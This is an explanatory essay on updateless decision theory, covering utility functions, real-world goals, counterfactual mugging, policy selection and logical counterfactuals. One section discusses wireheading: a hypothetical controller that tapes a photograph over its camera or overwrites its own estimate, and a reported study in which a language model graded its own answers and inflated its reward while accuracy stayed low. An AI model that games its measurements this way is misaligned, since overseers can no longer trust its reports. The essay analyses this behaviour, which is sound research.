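# Updateless decision theory: its utility function and real-world goals in AI

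## What it means for a machine to have a goal about the world

Updateless decision theory (UDT) describes how an agent should choose its actions, and was written with artificial agents in mind. An agent that follows UDT carries out the plan that is best according to its starting beliefs, and it does not change the weight it gives to different possible worlds when it observes something new. Its preferences rank the ways in which whole computer programs could run, where each program represents a universe the agent might be in. People who worry about advanced AI often picture a machine that pursues a goal in the physical world, such as making paperclips, and it is not obvious that such a goal can take the form UDT requires.

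The vocabulary for this question comes from economics, probability and the theory of computation, and a single imaginary machine can illustrate it. The machine is a factory controller running a device that bends wire into paperclips. The clips drop into a bin, and a camera above the bin counts them. The controller can change the device's speed and use a robot arm for maintenance.

### Outcomes, beliefs and policies

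An outcome is whatever the agent's preferences rank: for now, the number of paperclips in the bin at closing time. A utility function gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. The controller seldom knows exactly what an action will lead to, so it multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by the probability of that outcome given the action, and adds up the results. The sum is the action's expected utility:

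EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

Suppose normal speed yields 800 paperclips for certain, while high speed yields 1,200 with probability 0.6 and otherwise ends in a jam after 300. If utility equals the number of clips, high speed has an expected utility of 0.6 × 1,200 + 0.4 × 300 = 840, so the controller chooses it over the certain 800. If utility is the square root of the number of clips, high speed has an expected utility of about 27.7, compared with 28.3 for normal speed, so the controller chooses normal speed, even though its beliefs are the same in both cases. A utility maximiser is an agent that always chooses the option with the highest expected utility under its own utility function.

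In the 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern gave a reason why an agent's preferences should fit this formula. They assumed that the agent can compare any two lotteries, meaning gambles with known probabilities, and that its preferences are not circular. They also assumed that if it prefers A to B and B to C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. Their last assumption, called independence, is that an agent that prefers A to B still does so when each is mixed, in the same proportion, with the same third lottery. They proved that any agent that meets these conditions has a utility function such that it always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. Only the function's zero point and unit are arbitrary.

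The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem derives a utility function from an agent's preferences. If those preferences meet the theorem's conditions, the agent behaves as if it maximised expected utility, whether or not anyone wrote a utility function into it. The theorem does not restrict what the preferences are about. A controller's preferences could meet the conditions whether they concern camera readings or paperclips, so the theorem cannot settle whether a machine's goal is about one or the other.

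The agent also needs probabilities, and *Bayesian updating* is the standard way to revise them. The survey *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes it as starting with a large collection of possible environments and ruling out those that conflict with what the agent observes. In practice, most observations shift the odds without ruling anything out. Suppose the controller gives a 10% chance to a worn wire feeder, and a low count by mid-morning has probability 0.8 with a worn feeder and 0.1 with a sound one. After a low count, the chance of a worn feeder rises to 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.09), or about 47%. UDT is called updateless because it skips this step.

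A *policy* maps every input the agent might receive to an output. If the controller can receive ten readings and choose among three speeds, it has 3¹⁰, or 59,049, possible policies, because each policy assigns a speed to every reading, including those that never occur.

A *program* is a finite list of instructions for a computer, and its *execution history* is the full record of what it does when it runs. A toy program could stand for the factory. At each step it removes one length of wire, adds one clip to the bin, and sets the camera reading to the number of clips in view. Its history might begin with ten lengths of wire, no clips and a reading of zero, then nine lengths, one clip and a reading of one. The number of clips and the reading are separate entries in that record, and they would stop matching if the program also put something in front of the lens.

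Programs also offer a way to choose starting beliefs. A *universal prior* assigns probabilities to bit strings or worlds, giving more weight to those with shorter programs. The idea goes back to the mathematician Ray Solomonoff in the 1960s. Usually, an n-bit program has weight 2⁻ⁿ, so a 10-bit program counts 1,024 times as much as a 20-bit one, and a history's weight is the total weight of all the programs that produce it. A factory that makes a clip every 36 seconds needs a shorter program than one that does the same except on the third of May, so it starts out more probable. Program lengths depend somewhat on the programming language, and no computer can calculate the prior exactly, so it is more a theoretical standard than a working tool.

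### The count, the estimate and the paperclips

The controller observes the paperclips in its bin only through a camera, which sends it a number. It combines that number with information about the device's speed and the wire supply to keep an estimate of the paperclip count in memory. Its utility function could rank camera counts, its own estimates, or actual quantities of paperclips. These normally agree, so nobody watching the factory could tell which one the utility function ranks.

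Suppose a visitor tapes a photograph of an overflowing bin over the lens at noon, when the bin holds 400 clips. The camera count jumps to 5,000. In the controller's model of the factory, a bin cannot fill in one second, so the controller discounts the reading and keeps adding 100 clips an hour to its estimate, which reaches 800 at closing time, four o'clock. But the device jams just after the visitor leaves. At four, the camera count is 5,000, the estimate is 800, and there are 400 paperclips.

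What the controller values shows in what it does when it could cause such a gap itself. Suppose that the lens is clear, that the controller notices the jam at noon, and that it has time for one job. It can clear the jam, tape up a photograph, or overwrite the estimate in its own memory with a million. It predicts these results for closing time:

| Job | Camera count | Estimate in memory | Paperclips in the bin |
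|---|---|---|---|
| Clear the jam | 800 | 800 | 800 |
| Tape a photograph over the lens | 5,000 | 400 | 400 |
| Overwrite the estimate | 400 | 1,000,000 | 400 |

A controller that values the camera count tapes up the photograph, one that values the estimate overwrites its memory, and one that values paperclips clears the jam.

A controller that values its estimate and one that values paperclips both consult the same model when they decide, but they use it to predict different things. The first predicts what the memory cell will hold after each job, while the second predicts how many clips there will be. The second rates the overwriting job at 400 because its present model correctly shows that changing a memory cell makes no clips. *Embedded Agency* draws the same contrast for a box that issues rewards. An agent that wants high output from the box has a motive to hack it, but if the agent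 instead uses the box as it now stands to score the predicted results of its plans, the plan to hack the box gets a poor score.

The paperclip-valuing controller can still be wrong. With a cruder model, it might mistake the visitor's photograph for a full bin and stop the device early. That would be an error by its own standard, and if it found out, it would have a reason to remove the photograph.

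### Reward and wireheading

*Reward* is a number that an agent receives through an input channel and is built to accumulate. If the factory's owner connects the camera count to such a channel, the count becomes the controller's reward. People confuse reward with utility partly because a utility function can simply be the sum of rewards. LessWrong's entry on the *delusion box* describes reinforcement-learning agents, which are built to collect reward, as having utility that depends only on their inputs. But a utility function can also rank outcomes that never send a signal back to the agent. For example, paperclips shipped to a distant customer can add to the controller's utility even if it never receives a number confirming that they arrived.

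A controller that tapes up the photograph is *wireheading*, which means raising the measure of success by interfering with the measurement instead of achieving the goal. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2025) traces the term to 1954 experiments in which rats with electrodes in their brains stimulated themselves compulsively instead of seeking food. Boing Boing's *Wireheading* (2020) traces it to Larry Niven's science fiction, where addicts with wires in their pleasure centres starve to death.

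The boundary of wireheading is less clear than the taped-over lens suggests. In *Defining AI wireheading* (2019), AI researcher Stuart Armstrong considers a machine whose task is to raise air pressure. If it seizes the world's barometers, or builds a small dome around each one and pumps in air, it is wireheading. If it fills the whole atmosphere with carbon dioxide, the result is terrible, but Armstrong does not count it as wireheading because the machine changed the atmosphere itself rather than a narrow channel meant to measure it. He imagines the domes growing until they merge, and accepts that there is no sharp line between the two cases. He also defines wireheading relative to somebody's purpose. A controller whose utility function ranks camera counts does well by that function when it tapes up the photograph, and fails only at what its owner wanted.

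Africa and Ting give a simple proof of when tampering yields more reward than honest work. They separate the reward the agent receives, which depends on its observations, from the reward its designers intended, which depends on the true state of the world. Tape changes the camera's view without changing the bin, whereas honest work changes the view only by changing the bin. Suppose that rewards run from 0 to 1, that tampering is always available and always yields 1, and that honest work yields at most r per step, with r below 1. If the agent discounts future rewards by a factor γ per step, tampering forever is worth 1 + γ + γ² + …, which equals 1/(1 − γ). One step of honest work followed by the best possible future is worth at most r + γ/(1 − γ). Tampering is therefore worth at least 1 − r more, however patient the agent is.

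This prediction depends heavily on its assumptions. They would fail if the owner might notice the photograph and cut the power, because tampering would then no longer yield 1 at every step. When the assumptions hold, something like the predicted behaviour can appear in practice. Africa and Ting trained two small language models on grades the models gave their own answers. When Llama-3.1-8B summarised news articles, its reward climbed to about 0.95 while its measured accuracy stayed near 0.05, against roughly 0.20 for the same model trained on outside grades. Some of the gap between reward and accuracy was ordinary overconfidence, since the self-grades still exceeded accuracy by about 0.55 on this task when they had no effect on reward, compared with 0.92 when they were the reward.

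Replacing the reward with an explicit goal does not remove the problem if the goal refers only to the agent's inputs. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau considered four kinds of theoretical agent in an environment with a delusion box, a device that lets an agent control its own inputs. The box undermined the utility functions of the agents that sought reward, goals or accurate predictions, and only the agent that sought knowledge behaved as expected.

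### Dai's definition of a real-world goal

The controller discussed so far has a utility function that someone could write down. Many systems have no such function, and a definition that required one would exclude them. The programmer Wei Dai offered a looser definition in July 2012, in the discussion under his post *Work on Security Instead of Friendliness?* The post opens with a remark by the computer scientist Nick Szabo that talk of AI "goals" is, among other things, hopelessly vague. Dai replied that an AI has real-world goals if it tries to model its environment, generally succeeds, and chooses actions for their predicted effects on that environment.

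Saying that a machine has a goal about the world describes how it behaves, and the machine doesn't need a written utility function. Dai stated that UDT's utility function was one way to implement real-world goals and that other designs could have them too. *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* similarly observes that many people are goal-directed although they have no built-in goal.

An ordinary thermostat fails Dai's test. It reliably changes the room by switching on the heating below a set temperature, but it has no model of the room and predicts nothing. A thermostat that learns how long the house takes to warm up, and starts the boiler early for that reason, passes in a small way, so meeting the definition is a matter of degree.

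Whether a chess program has a goal about its environment depends on what counts as the environment. If the environment is the board, the program has such a goal, because it models the board, works out where its moves could lead, and chooses among them accordingly. It has no such goal if the environment is the room where the game is played, because it has no model of the opponent's chair or the power cable and does not evaluate its actions by their effect on them.

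If the factory controller merely speeds up whenever the count falls below a target, it fails Dai's definition, as a thermostat does. It meets the definition if it has a model of the factory and chooses among jobs by their predicted results, even if it values only the camera count. The camera and the tape are parts of the environment, and the controller tapes up the photograph because it predicts the effect on the camera. One of Dai's critics pointed out in the same discussion that a wire in the head is also part of external reality. Dai's definition picks out machines whose choices depend on predictions about the world, which is a weaker condition than having a goal about paperclips.

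The critic also had a more basic objection. He argued that anything a machine calculates about the outside world is a function of its sensory input, so the idea of a mathematical function that values external reality makes no sense. Dai answered that the same stream of inputs is compatible with different realities, depending on what the machine does. For example, a factory might have two chutes behind it, out of the camera's sight, one leading to a delivery van and the other to a furnace. The controller will never observe any effect of its choice of chute, but if it values paperclips, it still prefers the van. That seems enough to show that preferring certain inputs is different from preferring certain states of the world. The critic could still reply that the van and the furnace the controller considers are items in its model, so its utility function applies to the model and never to the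 world.

Dai responded by thinking of external reality as the collection of all possible universes. He had set out this idea in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), the post on the discussion site LessWrong that introduced what came to be called UDT. The post treats a universe as a program and gives the agent preferences over how such programs run. Whether a utility function of this kind can be about the world itself depends on how the agent uses it to choose.

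## How updateless decision theory chooses an action

Dai looked at choice from the position of the program, S, that has to make it. S can read its own source code. It receives a string of bits, X, that holds all its memories and sensory data, and it must return another string, Y. For the factory controller, X might contain the morning's camera readings, and Y might be a speed for the device or a job for the robot arm. Dai's original procedure of August 2009, which he later renamed UDT1, picks one output for the input it has received. Six months later, after finding a fault in UDT1, he introduced UDT1.1, which ranks complete policies.

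### UDT1 step by step

In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Dai first asks what follows if S returns Y instead of another string, Z. If a program calls S as a subroutine with input X, it receives Y, and everything it does afterwards may differ from what it would have done with Z. Dai also counts effects on programs that never call S. Suppose a second factory has a controller from another supplier, written in a different programming language, that gives the same output as S for every input. The two factories aren't connected, but if S returns "high speed" for a certain camera reading, the other controller does too. An agent choosing S's output therefore has to count what happens in both factories.

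On this view, a physical universe is a program with S running somewhere inside it. Nobody knows which program describes the real universe, so the designers give the agent a list of candidates, called *world programs* (P₁, P₂, P₃, …). They also supply a utility function, U, which assigns a number to each combination of execution histories (E₁, E₂, E₃, …), one for each world program. In the earlier examples an outcome was a number of paperclips in one bin, but here it covers every world program on the list. Dai left open how to restate an everyday goal as such a function.

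When X arrives, the agent goes through its possible outputs. For each Y, a component that Dai calls *mathematical intuition* estimates how the world programs would run if S returned Y on input X. The agent then returns the output with the highest expected utility. McAllister, in *Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory*, gives the rule as a formula:

EU_X(Y) = Σ M(X, Y, E) × U(E)

Here E is one combination of histories, and the sum runs over all such combinations. M(X, Y, E) is the probability, according to mathematical intuition, that the world programs would run exactly as E records if the agent returned Y on input X. For any X and Y, these probabilities add up to 1.

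The formula has the same structure as ordinary expected utility, but UDT1 uses the input differently. An ordinary agent that sees a low count by mid-morning raises its probability that the wire feeder is worn. UDT1 instead uses the low count to find where S receives that input in the world programs, because Y will take effect there. If a program never gives S this input, and nothing else in it depends on the answer, it runs the same way whatever Y is, so the agent can leave it out of the comparison without setting its weight to zero.

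An agent that never re-weights possible worlds might seem unable to learn. Dai worked through a case where it makes the same predictions as an agent that updates. An urn holds five red balls and five white ones. Before each draw, the agent states a probability that the ball will be red, and it scores the base-2 logarithm of the probability it gave to the colour that appears. Consider its answer, q, to the input "the first ball was red". The first ball is red in half of all possible orders, and in four-ninths of those the second ball is red as well, so the answer adds this much to the expected score:

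½ × [4/9 × log₂ q + 5/9 × log₂ (1 − q)]

The expression leaves out orders that begin with a white ball, because the agent never receives this input in those orders. The best q is 4/9, the same value Bayesian updating gives. An agent that updated would drop the ½, but the best q would be the same. If the agent treats every input this way, it scores a total of about −7.98 in every order, compared with −10 for an agent that says 0.5 each time.

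The same reasoning gives the agent a reason to run experiments. When a critic doubted this in 2012, Dai answered that an experiment lets the agent give different outputs for different results. This raises its expected utility even though the agent does not change the weight it gives each possible world.

### Counterfactual mugging

The two kinds of agent behave differently when events in one world depend on what the agent would do in another. The standard example is *counterfactual mugging*. Omega, an imaginary being that is good at predicting other agents, tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $100. On tails, it gives the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. The agent knows all this, and Omega now tells it that the coin landed heads.

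An agent that updates drops the tails world from its calculation. If it starts with $100, paying leaves it with nothing and refusing leaves it with $100, so it refuses.

Dai wrote the problem as a short program that takes the result of the toss as its input, which gives the agent one world to consider for heads and one for tails. The agent starts with $100 in both, and U is the average of the two final balances. Suppose for now that Omega never makes a mistake. If S pays when given the input "heads", the final balance is $0 in the heads world and $10,100 in the tails world, so the expected utility is 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 10,100 = 5,050. If S refuses, the balance is $100 in both worlds and the expected utility is only 100, so UDT1 pays.

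Dai did not say how accurate Omega is. The agent would have to inspect Omega's prediction routine and estimate that for itself. Suppose it concludes that Omega is right with probability p, whichever answer S gives:

| S's answer to "heads" | Omega's prediction | Probability | Balance after heads | Balance after tails | U |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | Right | p | $0 | $10,100 | 5,050 |
| Pay | Wrong | 1 − p | $0 | $100 | 50 |
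| Refuse | Right | p | $100 | $100 | 100 |
| Refuse | Wrong | 1 − p | $100 | $10,100 | 5,100 |

Paying has an expected utility of 5,050p + 50(1 − p), or 50 + 5,000p. Refusing has an expected utility of 100p + 5,100(1 − p), or 5,100 − 5,000p. Paying is better when 10,000p > 5,050, or p > 0.505, so Omega's predictions need to be only slightly more accurate than a coin toss. More generally, paying is worthwhile if it makes Omega more than one percentage point more likely to predict payment, because the $100 at stake is 1% of the prize.

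Many people find this result hard to accept, because the agent hands over $100 in a world where the coin has already landed heads and gets nothing back. The usual defence is that the agent's designer, who writes the code before the toss, would do better on average with an agent that pays. A comment under *Towards a New Decision Theory* generalises this into a rule that, on input X, the agent should return whatever its creator would have written next to X in a giant table of the best output for every possible input, if there had been time to fill one in. Someone who cares only about the world they are actually in can still reject this defence, and the algorithm contains no argument against them. The agent pays because U still includes the balance in the tails world after the input "heads" arrives.

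In other cases, updating costs the agent money in the actual world. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) describes an agent that trades on the stock market and a researcher who can predict it perfectly using a copy of its source code. The researcher can release a virus that will cost each of them at least $150 million unless the agent sends him $100 million within a day. He releases it only if he is confident that the agent will pay. Once the virus is out, an agent that updates would rather lose $100 million than $150 million, so it pays. The researcher foresees this and releases the virus. An agent that follows the best policy would refuse to pay, so the researcher does not release the virus.

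Soares and Fallenstein add a general argument for choosing policies. An agent that chooses among policies can always pick the one an updating agent would follow, but an updating agent cannot always imitate the best policy. This is an advantage only if the agent correctly estimates what each policy leads to. If the researcher releases the virus without predicting anything, the agent that refuses loses an extra $50 million.

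### Two copies and the move to whole policies

UDT1 considers one input at a time, and in February 2010 Dai published an example in which this fails. Omega copies the agent, numbers the copies 1 and 2, and tells each its number. Each must choose A or B without communicating with the other. Each receives $10 if they choose different letters and nothing if they choose the same one.

Copy 1 has to work out what its choice implies about copy 2. If it concludes, using its mathematical intuition, that copy 2 will choose the same letter, then A and B both pay nothing. If it concludes that copy 2 will choose the opposite letter, then both pay $10, so copy 1 has no reason to prefer either and may as well choose A. But copy 2 runs the same code, so it reasons the same way and also chooses A, and they get nothing.

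Dai's remedy, UDT1.1, sets the input aside at first and compares complete policies. In McAllister's notation, mathematical intuition now estimates how the world programs would run if the agent adopted a policy f:

EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E)

The agent finds the policy f* with the highest expected utility, and when it receives an input X, it returns f*(X). It can find f* before it receives any input, and if it remembers f*, it never needs to calculate an expected utility again.

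There are four possible policies for the two copies. If U is the total money won, the two policies that give both copies the same letter are worth nothing, and the two that give them different letters are worth $20 each. Both copies run the same code, so they break this tie in the same way. If they settle on "A for copy 1, B for copy 2", each copy looks up its number, and copy 1 chooses A and copy 2 chooses B.

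The difficulty in this example doesn't depend on the tie. Suppose the copies win $12 each if copy 1 chooses A and copy 2 chooses B, and $10 each if copy 1 chooses B and copy 2 chooses A. UDT1 still has no clear way to deduce a payoff from copy 1's choice alone, because the payoff also depends on how the same code responds to a different input. UDT1.1 instead considers both responses together.

One participant in the discussion of Dai's example defended UDT1 by constructing a mathematical intuition that leads to the right answer. It makes copy 1 certain that copy 2 will choose B, and copy 2 certain that copy 1 will choose A. Copy 1 then expects $20 in total from A and nothing from B, and copy 2 expects the reverse, so they choose differently and win. Nothing in the definition of UDT1 rules this out. A critic replied that the defender had chosen the probabilities to produce the answer he wanted,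 and that suitable probabilities could make the agent take any available action. The defender was right that a successful UDT1 agent exists, which was all he had claimed, but his example also shows how much the agent's behaviour depends on the mathematical intuition, which Dai left unspecified.

### What mathematical intuition has to do

Dai assumed that the agent has a "mathematical intuition", a placeholder for whatever subroutine forms its beliefs about the consequences of its choices. He called the handling of mathematical uncertainty an open problem. McAllister's formula likewise requires M to return probabilities but does not specify how M arrives at them. It also does not require M to have access to the full source code of the world programs.

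One part of the task is to estimate the results of calculations that are too long to carry out. Omega's prediction routine has a definite output, but the agent may lack the time to run it, so it needs a probability for that output. A less familiar part arises because S is a fixed program, so its code and the input "heads" allow only one answer. If S in fact pays, "S refuses" is as false as "7 is an even number", yet M still has to estimate what would happen if S refused. A supposition about what would follow if a program's output were different is called a *logical counterfactual*.

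Whoever writes the world program can decide, without noticing, whether a change in S's answer would change Omega's prediction. In Dai's version of counterfactual mugging, Omega's prediction routine takes S as an input, so it seems natural that the prediction would change too. But suppose that Omega has its own copy of the code, called S₁. S and S₁ give the same answer, but someone who thinks that choices matter only through their physical effects will deny that S₁ would have answered differently if S had, since nothing passes from the agent to the copy that Omega has already run. One critic worried on these grounds that UDT1 assumes the answer it claims to derive, because it depends on a description of the world in which the agent and Omega both call the same S.

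Soares and Fallenstein consider making the connections explicit in a diagram. Every place where the agent's algorithm runs would depend on a single node, and the agent would evaluate a policy by setting that node to the policy and tracing the effects through the rest of the diagram. But drawing the diagram requires recognising every copy of the algorithm in the world, including copies in other programming languages or in deliberately obscure code. The diagram would also have to cover opponents that are not exact copies. An opponent might do the same as the agent 80% of the time and the opposite otherwise, or act on a rough model of the agent that contains none of its code. Nobody has a general rule for how such an opponent's behaviour would change if the agent's algorithm gave a different output.

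### Searching for proofs

Soares and Fallenstein also describe a version of UDT that replaces intuition with formal proof. It needs no diagram, because a proof about the world program can establish where the agent's algorithm matters. The agent has a list of outcomes in order of preference and a list of policies. Starting with the best outcome, it checks whether Peano Arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, proves "if the agent's algorithm outputs this policy, the world program produces this outcome" for each policy in turn. It adopts the first policy for which a proof exists. If there is none, it moves on to the next best outcome.

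In a variant of the virus story, the researcher works from an old copy of the agent's source code. The outcomes, in millions of dollars, are 0 if he leaves the agent alone, −100 if the agent pays, and −150 if he releases the virus and the agent refuses. The procedure starts with the best outcome, 0, and tries "pay". No proof links that policy to an outcome of 0, because the researcher releases the virus against agents that pay. It then tries "refuse". The old copy would also refuse, so the researcher would never release the virus. This argument can be written as a proof that refusing leads to 0, so the agent adopts "refuse".

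This procedure defines a good choice more than it offers a practical way to find one. A search for a proof that does not exist may never end, so the procedure relies on a halting oracle, an imaginary device that can tell whether any program will ever stop. The procedure also fails when outcomes depend on chance, because no proof can then link a policy to a single outcome.

The *five-and-ten problem* reveals a stranger difficulty. An agent can take a $5 note or a $10 note, and it knows its own code. It looks through proofs until it has proved a payoff for each note, then takes the one with the higher payoff. Taking the $10 ought to be easy, but consider this statement:

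*If the agent takes the $5, it gets $5, and if it takes the $10, it gets $0.*

Suppose the agent finds a proof of the statement before it has proved any other payoffs. It compares $5 with $0 and takes the $5, which makes the first half of the statement true. The second half is also true, because the agent did not take the $10, and in formal logic an "if" statement is true whenever its condition is false. So if the agent proves the statement, the statement is true.

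Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, states that if a formal system can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true", the system can also prove the statement itself. The reasoning in the last paragraph seems to meet this condition, so the agent can prove that the $10 note is worth nothing and take the $5. Everything it has proved is true, but the proof is *spurious*, since the claim about the $10 holds only because the agent never takes it.

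The argument assumes that if a proof of the spurious statement exists, the agent will find it and act on it before finding the ordinary proof that the $10 note is worth $10. *Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem* objects that discussions of the problem blur the difference between what is provable and what a particular search finds. This assumption holds if the agent searches only for the spurious statement, but such an agent could never take the $10. It would take the $5 or search forever, which would make the failure much less interesting. The objection rules out a careless version of the argument, but at least one concrete agent with a sound proof system does take the smaller sum because of a spurious proof.

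Soares and Fallenstein's procedure avoids the trap when an agent applies it to its own algorithm. The agent starts with the best outcome, $10, and looks for a proof that taking the $5 leads to it. Taking the $5 leads to $5, so a proof that it leads to $10 would also prove that the agent does not take the $5. But the agent would take the $5 on finding that proof, and the axioms would be inconsistent. If the axioms are consistent, no such proof exists. The agent then proves that taking the $10 leads to $10, and takes the $10.

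That protection disappears when the procedure evaluates some other algorithm. Soares and Fallenstein consider a program that always outputs "low" and ask which of "high", "medium" and "low" would be its best policy, when these are worth 3, 2 and 1 respectively. One can prove from the axioms that the program never outputs "medium". Anything follows from a false assumption, so one can also prove that if it output "medium", the result would be 3. The procedure may therefore rate "medium" as best, although "high" is better. Logical implication would give the right answer here only by luck, which suggests that it does not capture what people mean when they ask what would have happened.

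### Probabilities for mathematical statements

McAllister's formula requires probabilities, but the agent can learn only certainties from formal proof. In 2016, researchers proposed *logical induction* as a way to assign probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. It works like a market in which simple programs, called traders, buy and sell bets on these statements, and the price of each bet serves as the statement's probability. A system of prices counts as a logical inductor if no trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

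This condition implies, for example, that if a program only ever produces outputs within a certain range, a logical inductor learns this in good time. If the late digits of π are hard to predict, it learns to give about a 10% probability to the claim that a particular late digit is 7. An agent with such a method could estimate the output of Omega's prediction routine without running it to the end. Dai wanted mathematical intuition to do much of this, although many of the guarantees hold only in the long run and provide little assurance about any single decision.

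The part about outputs that S will not give remains unsolved. Suppose the agent chooses between $5 and $10 every day, and estimates the value of taking the $10 from bets that count only on days when it does so. A trader can bet that taking the $10 leads to disaster. If the agent therefore never takes it, the bets are never settled. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* describes a trader that exploits a gap like this without losing money, and can do so again in the next round. The post treats the spurious proofs as another case of the same problem.

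One attempted repair is to make the agent explore by occasionally taking each action at random. The agent then collects evidence about the $10, and the trader loses its bets. The equivalent for proof-based agents is the "chicken rule". If the agent proves that it will not take some action, it immediately takes that action, so a consistent proof system can never prove in advance that the agent won't take it.

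Exploration works well for banknotes because a note is worth the same whether the agent takes it deliberately or at random. In counterfactual mugging, exploration can mislead the agent if Omega predicts only what the agent would do deliberately and ignores its random choices. An agent that normally refuses will sometimes pay at random when the coin lands heads, and it will lose $100 each time. When the coin lands tails, Omega will still predict a refusal and pay nothing. The agent will collect plenty of evidence that paying is a mistake, although a deliberate habit of paying would earn it $10,000 every time the coin landed tails. Exploration also requires the agent to try actions that may be disastrous.

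Even with good probabilities, UDT1.1 would have to search an enormous number of policies. A 2024 series of posts on a version called UDT1.01 described the scale of this problem. Suppose an agent makes ten decisions, with two possible observations between one decision and the next and two possible actions each time. There are 1,023 points at which it might have to act, so it has 2¹⁰²³ policies to compare, a number with 308 digits. No search method can avoid this in general, because for any policy there is some world that rewards that policy and punishes every other.

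The 2024 posts address this by considering only worlds with enough regular structure for an agent to learn about them. The agent then improves its choices one at a time, much as UDT1 did, until no single change improves its policy. This loses some of the coordination that the two copies needed, but a computer might be able to complete the search. However, the opening setup assumes a function that gives the probability of each observation under every policy. As the posts acknowledge, UDT1.1 has always relied on a vast amount of information that somebody put into the problem at the start. In counterfactual mugging, that information includes how Omega responds to an agent that pays and to one that refuses, which mathematical intuition was supposed to work out.

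### What the utility function means without mathematical intuition

In the version of UDT that McAllister describes, the designers specify the utility function U separately from the mathematical intuition M. U assigns a number to each combination of histories, so anyone can prefer histories in which the toy factory makes more clips without having any view about which histories are more likely. One participant in the 2012 discussion of Dai's idea of a real-world goal objected that UDT's utility function has no formal definition because its meaning depends on mathematical intuition, which, taken literally, is wrong about this version.

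Two agents with identical preferences can make opposite choices if they have different views of what would follow from an answer. In counterfactual mugging, with the same U as before, if an agent's mathematical intuition treats Omega's prediction as independent of S's answer, paying costs $100 in the heads world and gains nothing in the tails world. Refusing then has an expected utility 50 higher than paying, so the agent refuses.

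Ordinary agents with the same preferences can also act differently, since they may hold different beliefs. Two factory controllers might disagree about how often the device jams at high speed, but they can run it at high speed and count the jams. UDT's estimates are harder to check. S always gives the same answer to the same input, so nobody can observe what would have happened if it had given a different one. Similar cases provide some evidence, but the agent needs a theory of those same counterfactuals to decide which cases are similar enough.

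The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz makes a related point about functional decision theory, a close relative of UDT developed by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. In his example, a demon has put a million dollars in a box because it foresaw that the player would take only that box and leave a second one. The player can see the money, but under functional decision theory the player must still consider what the box would contain if the theory recommended taking both. Applying the theory in detail requires a way to calculate probabilities under that supposition, and Yudkowsky and Soares accept that the supposition is impossible.

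The 2012 participant also raised a difficulty about U. Once S is fixed, a world program that takes no random input has exactly one execution history, but U also assigns numbers to histories the program cannot produce. It is unclear what a preference among impossible histories would be about. McAllister's definition offers a partial answer, since it includes the histories that each program might produce *so far as the algorithm or its writers know*. U then ranks possibilities that they have not yet ruled out. That makes sense for an agent with limited knowledge, but an agent that could work out everything about its world programs would have only one combination of histories left to rank.

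In the proof-based version, the agent's choice can also depend on how the designers write the goal in code, even when every outcome keeps its value. The agent acts on what it can prove about a fixed program that calculates the outcome. Two programs may always calculate the same outcome, but an agent with limited time may be able to prove a useful fact about only one of them.

These difficulties matter far less in an ordinary factory. When the controller chooses between the delivery van and the furnace, the designers can replace the call to S in the world program with the answer "van", run the rest of the program, and do the same with "furnace". Each run produces a definite record, which the designers can compare using U. The method works as long as S appears at only one place in the world and nothing else depends on how S would answer. It would give the wrong result for the second factory,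 whose controller always gives the same output as S, because replacing the call in one factory leaves the other controller's answer unchanged.

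## How the utility function combines belief and preference

In counterfactual mugging, U was the average of the agent's final balances after heads and after tails. The ½ that multiplies each balance is part of U, the function that expresses what the agent wants, though it looks like the probability of a fair coin. The designers set it when they write the code, and no observation changes it afterwards. The two ½s are *world weights*, numbers that determine how much each possible world counts in the agent's choice.

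Mathematical intuition supplied p, the probability that Omega predicts correctly, because the output of Omega's prediction routine is a fact about a calculation. An ordinary agent would treat both p and the two weights of ½ as beliefs. In UDT, the weights represent uncertainty about which program describes the universe, and mathematical intuition handles uncertainty about what a given program does. If Omega had looked up a distant digit of π instead of tossing a coin, the ½ could also have come from mathematical intuition.

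### Preferences that split and preferences that do not

*Towards a New Decision Theory* distinguishes two cases. In the simpler one, what the agent wants to happen in one world program does not depend on what happens in any other. U then splits into a weight for each program and a separate utility function for that program's history:

U(E₁, E₂, …) = w₁ × u₁(E₁) + w₂ × u₂(E₂) + …

In the general case, the agent's preferences about one world depend on events in another, and only a utility function over the whole list of histories can express such preferences.

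Suppose there are two world programs, and the agent cares about how many bars of chocolate it gets in each. One policy yields 5 bars in both, and another yields 12 in the first and 1 in the second. An agent that values the sum prefers the uneven policy, by 13 to 10, while an agent that values the product prefers the even one, by 25 to 12.

The agent that values the sum makes the same choices as an ordinary agent that thinks each world is equally likely to be real, because half the total is the expected number of bars at even odds. It is harder to assign probabilities to the worlds when the agent values the product, because how much the first world matters depends on the number of bars in the second. An extra bar in the first world adds 12 to the product if the second world has 12 bars, but only 1 if the second world has a single bar.

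There is a way to disguise the product as a sum, since the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. If every amount is positive, ranking policies by log c₁ + log c₂ puts them in the same order as ranking them by c₁ × c₂. The agent could then pass for an ordinary one that gives each world a probability of ½ and gains less from each additional bar. The disguise fails when the agent is unsure what its policies lead to. Suppose the amounts depend on a digit of π that the agent cannot calculate, and its mathematical intuition gives even and odd a probability of ½ each:

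| Policy | Bars if the digit is even | Bars if the digit is odd | Expected sum | Expected product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched | 1 and 1 | 9 and 9 | 10 | 41 |
| Crossed | 1 and 9 | 9 and 1 | 10 | 9 |

Under either policy, each world has an even chance of 1 bar and of 9 bars. A utility function that splits evaluates each world separately, so it must rate the two policies equally, whatever its weights. The agent that values the product strongly prefers the matched policy. Dai's simpler case therefore requires more than always preferring extra chocolate in any one world. The agent must care only about the chances within each world, not about whether good results in different worlds occur together.

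Other preferences cannot be expressed as a weighted sum of separate utilities for each world, even when every result is certain. For example, an agent might want a poem to survive in at least one world. Saving it in the first world then matters only if the second world has lost it.

### Why choices do not reveal the weights

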